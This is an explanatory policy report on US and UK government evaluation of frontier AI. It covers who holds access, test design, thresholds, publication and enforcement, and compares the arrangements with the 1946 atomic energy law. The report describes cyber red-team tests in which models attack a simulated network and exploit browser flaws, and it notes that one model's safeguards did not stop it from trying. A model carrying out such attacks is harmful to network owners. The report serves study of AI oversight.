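# Civilian or security agency: who should evaluate frontier AI?

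## What does an agency take charge of when it evaluates frontier AI?

When a government evaluates frontier AI, it tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, or has others test them, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers also check how reliably a model's safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. Some tests take place before a company releases the model and some after.

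Government evaluation of frontier AI dates from November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced a testing body and put it in a civilian department. American national security officials have since gained a larger role in the work, and in 2026 they and the Commerce Department openly disagreed over that role.

The United States has faced similar choices before. In 1946 Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission instead of the army. From the 1970s on, the National Security Agency helped develop the encryption standards that banks and other civilians use. How well either precedent fits AI depends on what an agency gains when a government puts it in charge of evaluation.

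### The bodies involved

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It helps industry write voluntary standards but does not regulate companies.

NIST's AI testing center has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an instruction from President Trump that Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. This report uses CAISI for the whole period. The center gets $10 million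 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (which the administration now also calls the War Department), intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own systems. The National Cyber Director, currently Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. His office does no testing of its own, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited him and the White House science adviser to co-manage CAISI.

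Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

### A cyber test from access to report

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, by July 27. Government testers at Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI examined how much the model could help a cyberattacker, and on July 23 they posted their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

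The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the testers' access, so they could run only some of their usual tests. One they did run was "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker can get from a first foothold in the network to full control of it in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 the foothold, told it to attack, and capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

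In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the path once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the previous month's strongest open-weight model, averaged 11. The testers also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it produced no such attacks.

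The published report concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had directed it to and given it access. It also noted that the simulation has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The scores are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how an attack on a well-guarded bank would go.

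They also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same network in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute found that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

### Five powers in one word

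"Evaluation" can cover five different powers: getting access to the model, designing the tests, setting the threshold for the verdict, publishing the results, and acting on them. An agency has custody of evaluation when it controls the first four. It may still have no power to stop a dangerous model.

An evaluating agency needs access to more than the version on public sale, which is often the wrong one to test. If a model refuses to help with an attack, the tester learns little about whether it could have helped. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a version that follows instructions without refusing, the means to retrain it, and regular talks with the company's engineers. American developers grant access through agreements with NIST's center, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and Google DeepMind,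 Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Under the 2026 agreements, developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). An agency that also breaks into foreign networks could use an unguarded hacking model in its own operations.

Whoever designs the tests decides which harms count, what sort of attacker to imagine and how hard to push the model. UK AISI begins with a risk model, which sets out how an ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on a power grid. It then plans its testing in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If these find something worrying, specialists spend a week or two drawing out the model's full abilities by hand. The most serious cases can take several weeks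 and include trials with human volunteers. The institute writes down its methods and drafts the format of its report before the model arrives, which makes it harder to change the tests to suit the results. Design choices still affect the results, however. The institute expected Mythos Preview to get further with a larger token allowance.

A threshold is the test result at which someone should act. Kimi K3 was measured reaching step 17 of 32, but deciding whether that is too far requires a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Power over thresholds includes setting them and ruling that a particular model has crossed one. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director makes this determination for cyber abilities, using a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the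 order has one official both write the standard and apply it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

Agencies usually publish some of their evaluation work and withhold the rest. UK AISI decided early on to keep its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and to release selected parts of its results, as techUK (2024) reported. An agency might publish a score but not the threshold, or report on foreign models but not domestic ones. A government can also withhold the rules for testing. In September 2026 the White House had still not released the testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

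Acting on test results can mean anything from a private warning to a ban. UK AISI has no power over whether a developer releases a model, and it considers the science too young for a test to certify a model as safe. Executive Order 14409 likewise states that its testing provisions should not be read as creating a licensing requirement. Other parts of a government may still act when the testers cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

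Older kinds of government testing divide these powers in different ways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration holds nearly all of them for cars. It can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, crash it, publish the data and set binding standards. NIST uses far fewer of them in its work on face recognition. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes how developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms since 2017, and how NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. NIST does not ban any algorithms, and buyers use the rankings to choose among them. Testing an unreleased frontier model resembles the face-recognition case in one respect, because the tester cannot buy the model.

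### What makes an agency civilian

A civilian agency has a main mission other than defense, intelligence or policing, and its work is public by default. A security agency works mainly on defense or intelligence and keeps its work secret unless there is a reason to release it. Auditors, courts, journalists and any citizen who files a records request can examine much of what a civilian agency does. A security agency answers mainly to people with clearances, including congressional committees that meet behind closed doors.

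Uniforms are a poor way to tell a security agency from a civilian one. The NSA employs thousands of civilians, and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has a uniformed service whose officers run the government's ocean research ships and fly into hurricanes.

The Energy Department is harder to classify. It has a civilian secretary and funds a great deal of open science, but it also designs and builds the country's nuclear weapons. The definition works only if we apply it to parts of the department rather than the whole. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, is a security agency because of its mission and secrecy, even though it is under a civilian secretary. A laboratory doing unclassified physics for the same department is civilian. Giving AI testing to the Energy Department would therefore leave unclear whether a civilian or security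 agency was in charge until someone specified which part of the department would do it.

A civilian agency may still do some of its work in secret. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sits in the Department of Homeland Security beside border police and the Secret Service, but its own job is to help civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities defend their computers. It does this largely by publishing warnings and advice, so it counts as civilian. Under Executive Order 14409, however, it also helps to build the classified cyber test, and most of the outsiders who could normally check its work cannot see that part of it.

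### Secrecy, divided duties and capture

Much of the pressure toward secrecy exists because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications or, more broadly, can serve both protection and attack. Lasers and aircraft electronics are standard examples of dual-use goods, and countries coordinate export controls on them through the Wassenaar Arrangement. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and intruders exploit them. A detailed test report can also be dual-use, because it may show which attacks work.

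Classification is the US government's formal system for restricting information whose release could damage national security. Its three levels, from least to most expected damage, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Readers need both a clearance and a work-related need to know. An agency can also protect information without classifying it. UK AISI, for example, divides its staff into named groups, shows each group only what its work requires, and gives code names to companies and individual test exercises.

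An agency has a dual mission when it holds two duties that can conflict. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so it has reason both to exploit a flaw it discovers and to fix it. Civilian agencies can face similar conflicts. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center tests American models for dangers while acting as the industry's main contact in government. It also works to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which a damaging test result could make harder.

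Capture means steering an agency toward the interests of an industry, a partner agency or a political faction instead of the public's. Scholars disagree about how it happens. ABC News reported that critics of the White House's growing role in CAISI fear a form of capture in which officials alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies. The report documents no altered finding. Others told the reporter that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

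### The two simple positions

The first argument for a security agency is that its intelligence officers see what hostile states and criminals are attempting. A tester without that information may measure the wrong ability or set the risk threshold in the wrong place. UK AISI, a civilian body, acknowledges that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Security agencies also have cleared staff and long experience in keeping secrets. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) sharply criticizes the NSA's role but grants that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

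Supporters of a civilian agency reply that a verdict is of little use if nobody outside the agency can check it. Hickok compares AI testing with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria, invite comments and leave records that courts and independent experts can examine. If the threshold is secret, researchers cannot tell whether the agency applies it consistently, and a small developer cannot tell how close it is to meeting it. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their own use.

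A security agency's knowledge of threats matters most for designing tests and setting thresholds, while a civilian agency's public credibility matters most once a result is published or someone acts on it. A government could try to combine the two, as the United States has done on a modest scale. In November 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a joint testing group chaired by the civilian institute. The NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health were among its first members, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Such a group can bring secret knowledge into a civilian agency's tests, but the public still has to take the secret part of the results on trust because it has no way to check it.

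## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and what changed in 2026?

In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration divided the testing of commercial models between civilian and security agencies. A civilian institute, now called CAISI, coordinated the testing, and security agencies did the parts that required secrets. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a joint testing group that NIST announced in November 2024, was part of this arrangement. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the presidential memorandum behind the arrangement, which had put CAISI at the center of other agencies' testing. CAISI still tests models, but an executive order he signed that month made the NSA's director the deciding official for hacking abilities.

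### The division of labor in 2024

The AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order from President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In October 2024 the White House followed it with a national security memorandum that set out which agency should test for what. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) summarized the institute's role as voluntary, unclassified testing. Within 180 days the institute had to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. It would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it could do harm on its own, and whether it could build other models with the same abilities.

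The NSA was responsible for the classified cyber tests. Working through its AI Security Center, it had 120 days to develop a fast, systematic way to measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, was responsible for testing nuclear and radiological risks. Its testers had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. Where appropriate, they would also test a modified version, since extra training can bring out abilities the original model does not show.

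The memorandum divided responsibility for chemical and biological weapons among several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and the civilian institute had 210 days to draw up a joint plan for classified tests, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project that could run them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described these weapons as Homeland Security's responsibility, but the memorandum also gave work to the other two.

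Any agency that tested a model for safety had to give the civilian institute its results within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. The institute also had to send the president a yearly summary of the findings, with a judgment on whether the testing methods were good enough. The military and the spy agencies decided for themselves, without the institute, whether a model suited their own use.

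NIST presented the TRAINS taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and the Pentagon's members included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The members would jointly develop tests and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The NSA was in charge of classified cyber testing well before 2026, but it had to coordinate that work with a civilian institute and hand over its results.

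### What the June 2026 memorandum replaced

When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's executive order, but the 2024 memorandum stayed in force until June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* confirms that this is the official number of the 2024 memorandum.

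NSPM-11 removed the old memorandum's provisions for testing commercial models more than it replaced them. It mostly concerns how military and intelligence agencies buy, adapt and use AI. Its fifteen addressees do not include the Commerce Secretary, and it mentions neither Commerce nor NIST. The old memorandum no longer requires other agencies to send CAISI their results or authorizes CAISI to speak to developers for the whole government.

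The new memorandum gave the NSA more work. Together with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, it must form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security uses. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review these methods, so NIST has no formal role in approving them.

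Nobody outside government can tell from NSPM-11 who now tests models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. The Energy Department may well have continued its testing, because the memorandum does not change the authority that agencies hold by law. The TRAINS taskforce was still active in May 2026. A classified annex was due by early September and could contain new assignments.

CAISI's position is now less secure. It is still the industry's main contact in government, but it holds that role under the Commerce Secretary's 2025 plan, which a later secretary could change without the president's signature.

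### The dispute over a testing center

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set off the dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. The company instead gave it to a limited set of organizations that run much of the country's critical infrastructure (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should examine such a model before its release.

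The Commerce Department moved first. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. Axios reported that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. CAISI now had agreements with five of the leading American developers. But within days its staff had to remove the announcement from NIST's website, without being told why.

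The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large AI evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. As Trump prepared to travel to China, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported a sharp split, which one source called a "knife fight," over the intelligence agencies' role.

Commerce officials objected that companies hand over their models voluntarily and might stop if the work moved to the intelligence agencies. They also expected other countries to see American safety testing as a weapon. In May there was little experience to test either prediction against. The NSA took part in the TRAINS taskforce, but under a civilian chair, so companies working with the group were not dealing only with a spy agency.

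A third group in the administration, aides close to the technology industry, wanted as little testing as possible. They argued that any regulation could slow American companies. Their view prevailed in May, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing at the last minute. He had been due to sign it on May 21, but said the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology." The lobbying firm BGR relayed reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns a few hours earlier. The delay did not settle whether Commerce or the intelligence agencies should do the testing.

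There are conflicting accounts of the May draft. According to The Next Web, it would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. BGR compared the draft with the order Trump signed and found only two notable differences. The signed order does not mention CAISI or require such reports, so if BGR is right, the draft was less favorable to CAISI than The Next Web suggests. More than one draft may also have circulated.

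Trump signed the revised order in private on June 2. One change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some industry officials had asked for 14. The other changed whom the officials building the tests consult. The draft named the director of NIST, but the signed version names the Commerce Secretary, acting "through" the director, so NIST's advice on a technical test now formally comes from a member of the cabinet.

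BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won on timing but lost on substance, since Trump signed practically the same document two weeks later. Neither agency camp won outright. The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence or create a center under that official, but it gives the power to decide to the NSA, one of the agencies the director oversees.

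### Who builds, who advises and who decides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three departments in charge of the work, with a 60-day deadline: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the director of the NSA), and Homeland Security (through the director of CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

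The three departments together build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber abilities. They also design a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models. A model that crosses the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model."

Under the first of the two sentences about that threshold, the three departments are to develop the benchmark "and determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The second gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, which can be read in three ways.

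Suppose the benchmark scores models from 0 to 100. On the narrowest reading of the order, the NSA's director only sets the threshold, say 70. The grammar favors this reading, because the threshold is the only thing "determined" up to that point in the text. Under this reading, the order doesn't say which official decides whether a model is covered if it scores 69 on one run and 72 on another. The framework only lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out.

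On another reading, the three departments jointly choose 70, and the NSA's director rules on each model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) read it this way, reporting that the NSA would decide which systems meet the threshold. The framework's wording gives this some support, since its "determine" refers to individual models. The director might also do both, as the Federation of American Scientists assumed in its objection to the order. BGR's phrase, that the director gets "the final determination," fits all three readings.

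NIST's role depends on what "determination" means. The director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Defense Department. This list omits Commerce, NIST and the Treasury, even though the Treasury is one of the three departments in charge. If "determination" covers only rulings on individual models, NIST still advises on where the threshold should be. If it covers the threshold, NIST can advise on how to build the test but has no guaranteed say in what score counts as dangerous. Washington Technology reports that the NSA consults all the agencies that build the benchmark, including NIST, but the order does not require that.

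The NSA can still ask NIST for advice, but it is not required to, so NIST has no grounds to complain if the NSA leaves it out.

### Cyber abilities, 30 days and no license

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is excellent at helping someone grow a dangerous virus but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers under its own agreements, but the order does not require anyone to set a threshold for them.

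Under the order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners." The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and they might include a power company or a bank. A developer planning to give its partners a model on October 1 could give it to the government as early as September 1. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the partners would use the model for a while in between, and the order does not specify for how long.

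Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework as the order outlines it. Three days may be enough for a round of automated tests, but not for the several weeks of work that UK AISI gives the most serious cases.

The scheme is voluntary. Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite it as the legal basis for blocking a release. They can still use other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone because it could not easily tell which users were foreigners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

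### From the August framework to December

The 60 days ran out on August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to a White House official, talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In October, outsiders still could not say which models the framework covered. Conner also asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AISI could lose the early access to American models that it depends on.

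Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary program, though the deputy director did not say which companies had joined. There is a practical case for such broad access, since nobody can know that a model falls below the threshold without testing it. The order lets developers submit models whose status is uncertain, but it does not require them to submit any models.

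CAISI's new name probably stems from a September executive order requiring every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to NIST, CAISI now offers to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, for example in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies on testing methods.

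This leaves the government with two sets of cyber tests, one public in principle and one classified. CAISI kept running its own tests after the June order, including a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two sets may produce different results for the same model, and no published rule determines which result prevails, except that only the classified benchmark can make a model "covered." Work on foreign models also overlaps. CAISI leads assessments of adversaries' systems, while NSPM-11 directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI.

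On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force." The task force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither report names a member from the Commerce Department.

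Trump's announcement gave the task force the job of coordinating the government's work and hearing from companies, consumers and religious groups, but not testing models. The National Cyber Director's office had wanted the intelligence director to run a testing center. Clayton's influence instead comes from bringing together the departments that test models or act on the results.

The NSA may already be doing much more than the order describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. By this account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, a practice VandeHei likens to "a secret regulatory regime." The article does not identify the models, the officials who described the practice or the legal power used. A voluntary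 scheme would allow companies to hold models back at the NSA's request, but a binding refusal would need some authority other than section 3.

VandeHei's main example is that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but no immediate threat.

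The episode is evidence against the Commerce officials' prediction that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies took a larger role. At least three of the biggest developers brought the NSA some of their most sensitive findings. But they may have felt they had little choice after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. They also went to CAISI, so the episode doesn't show how they would behave if the NSA were the only option.

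### Who holds the five powers now

Agencies now split control over access, test design, thresholds, publication and action differently depending on the danger. The table separates tests of hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409 from testing outside the order.

| Power | Hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409 | Testing outside the order |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The federal government, if the developer volunteers a model. The NSA wants to see all models. | CAISI, through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. |
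| Design of the tests | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and White House officials. | CAISI, for unclassified tests. The Energy Department had the nuclear tests under the 2024 memorandum, and NSPM-11 does not reassign them. |
| Threshold | The NSA's director, who may set the threshold, rule on each model or do both. | Neither the order nor NSPM-11 gives anyone this power. |
| Publication of results | The three departments in charge may share assessments with developers and researchers. The order does not provide for public release. | CAISI publishes some assessments, mainly of Chinese models, but officials above it can have its pages taken down. |
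| Acting on results | The order gives nobody the power to block a release. VandeHei reports that the NSA slows some models anyway. | CAISI can only advise. Its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict a model through export controls. |

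## Why did Congress give atomic energy to a civilian commission in 1946?

In 1946 Congress put nearly all atomic energy work under one new civilian-led body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whereas Trump's June 2026 order divided AI testing among several agencies. The first bill before Congress would have let army and navy officers run the atomic program. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and President Truman came to think it gave him too little control. Congress chose a civilian commission, but only after adding a formal channel for military objections and a secrecy law that carried the death penalty for some offenses.

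### An Army project without a peacetime owner

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the US Army controlled the country's atomic knowledge, factories and bombs. Its Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State and designed weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Companies and universities ran most of the sites under Army contracts. With the war over, scientists were returning to their universities, some contractors wanted to leave, and nobody knew who would own the laboratories in a year's time.

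Planning for postwar atomic policy began before the war ended. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory issued a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" in July 1944 that outlined plans for atomic research and called for an international organization to prevent nuclear war. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise Truman on the bomb, and it also took up postwar legislation. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the bill. It would have let the military keep shaping atomic research with little oversight from other agencies, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

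Truman asked Congress for an atomic energy commission on October 3, 1945. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill the same day.

### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced the main alternative on December 20. Both bills moved atomic energy from the War Department to a new commission, but differed over who could sit on it and how much it could keep secret.

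| | May-Johnson bill (October 1945) | McMahon bill as introduced (December 1945) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could serve | Nine commissioners, who could include serving officers | Five commissioners, with no exemption allowing serving officers |
| Commissioners' time | Part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the program | Full-time |
| The military's role | Officers could be commissioners, administrator or deputy | No military seat and no military advisory body |
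| Secrecy and penalties | Strict controls on nuclear information, with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine | Free release of basic science; the commission could restrict technical information under the Espionage Act |
| Presidential control | The president appointed the commissioners, but they chose the administrator | The president appointed the commissioners and could dismiss them at will |

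McMahon's bill was liberal about information but strict about property. According to a study by Richard Hewlett, the AEC's historian, included in a 1980 U.S. Congress report on secrecy, the bill banned private ownership of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the facilities that used it. It also required inventors to hand over related patents for compensation. Hewlett called the result an absolute government monopoly. The two camps therefore largely agreed that the government should control atomic energy, but disagreed about which officials should do it.

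### The War Department's case

Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, told the House Military Affairs Committee on October 9 that his department was asking to give up its authority because atomic energy now reached far beyond military affairs. The bill did end the Army's ownership. It allowed officers to serve as commissioners but did not reserve any seats for them, and the president would choose all nine commissioners with the Senate's consent.

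Groves favored part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would accept the job. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had directed much of the country's wartime research, also testified for the bill, arguing that such a dangerous technology needed a commission with wide powers. The War Department wanted Congress to act fast, before the project lost more of its staff, and May closed the hearings after one day.

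The weak point in Patterson's argument was that civilian control would depend on whom the president and the commission appointed. A president could name several officers as commissioners, and they could help choose another officer as administrator. The part-time civilian commissioners would rely on that administrator for most of what they knew about the program. Under the bill, Groves could lawfully have kept running it as administrator.

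### The scientists' campaign

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory and Oak Ridge led the opposition. Atomic Archive reports that they had tolerated military control of research during the war but wanted free scientific exchange to resume in peacetime. They found the proposed penalties especially hard to accept. Under them, a physicist who discussed a new measurement with a colleague at another university might have to worry about going to prison.

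But some of the project's most famous scientists, including Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer, considered the bill acceptable. Fermi still warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was "free and outside of control."

The opponents had little political experience but plenty of public attention. They wrote to members of Congress, visited them and talked to reporters. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some even spoke of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. TIME also reported that critics including the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Herbert Anderson spoke out against the bill's secrecy or its view of the atom as mainly a weapon. That autumn, local associations at the laboratories joined in a national federation. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which objected in 2026 to the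 NSA's role in setting and applying the AI threshold. Church groups, unions and professional societies helped spread the federation's message.

The House committee reopened its hearings for one more day, took testimony from critics and began revising the bill. Events in the Senate did more to stop it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan used a parliamentary maneuver to keep the bill from moving quickly through the Military Affairs Committee. In late October the Senate set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, whose mandate covered the "development, use, and control" of atomic energy, according to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history of the project. McMahon became its chairman. Its scientific adviser was Edward Condon, a physicist who had just become director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

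Truman withdrew his support for May-Johnson late in 1945. The scientists' protests had made the bill politically hard to defend, and his own advisers separately warned him that any president would struggle to direct part-time commissioners who picked their own administrator. That objection would have applied even to an all-civilian commission. McMahon's bill addressed it by making commissioners full-time and letting the president dismiss them.

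### The spy case and the Vandenberg amendment

Groves opposed the McMahon bill when hearings on it began in January 1946. According to Atomic Archive, he thought its security provisions were too weak and its military presence too small, and he objected to the rule that commissioners serve full-time. Truman sided with McMahon and endorsed an all-civilian commission in a public letter in early February.

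On February 15 the Canadian government announced that it had detained suspects in a Soviet spy ring. Its evidence came from Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk who had left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa the previous September with a bundle of documents. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the atomic project and passed samples of uranium to the Soviets.

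The case was poor evidence that soldiers kept secrets better than civilians, since the Army had been guarding the American project while Soviet agents were spying on it. But it strengthened the senators' belief that there was a secret to guard. Many scientists had told them that no secret would last, because physicists in other countries could work out the same laws of nature. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that the senators wanted to keep the secret anyway, and that the question for them was now whether civilians or the military should guard it.

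In March, Vandenberg proposed a military board to advise the commission. His first version let the board take up any matter it considered relevant to "the common defense and security," which might have covered almost anything the commission did, from buying uranium to funding a university laboratory. The scientists and their allies protested that the amendment would bring back military control, and in early April the committee limited the board to "military applications."

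The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as Congress passed it, calls this body the Military Liaison Committee. The secretaries of war and the navy chose its members. The commission had to consult the committee on matters such as designing, making and storing bombs, allocating material for military research, and controlling information about weapons. The committee decided which matters counted as military applications. Each body had to keep the other fully informed.

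Suppose the commission planned to release a paper on plutonium chemistry, and the officers thought it would help a foreign bomb program. They could recommend in writing that the commission not publish it. If the commission went ahead, the officers could take the dispute to the two secretaries, and if either secretary agreed with them, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final. The officers could not overrule the commission themselves. The Act did not specify whether the commission had to wait during an appeal.

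The compromise gave the military knowledge of the commission's plans and a way to appeal to the president, while civilians kept the power to make the initial decisions. Executive Order 14409 gives NIST no such way to appeal the NSA's decisions on AI models.

### From dissemination to control

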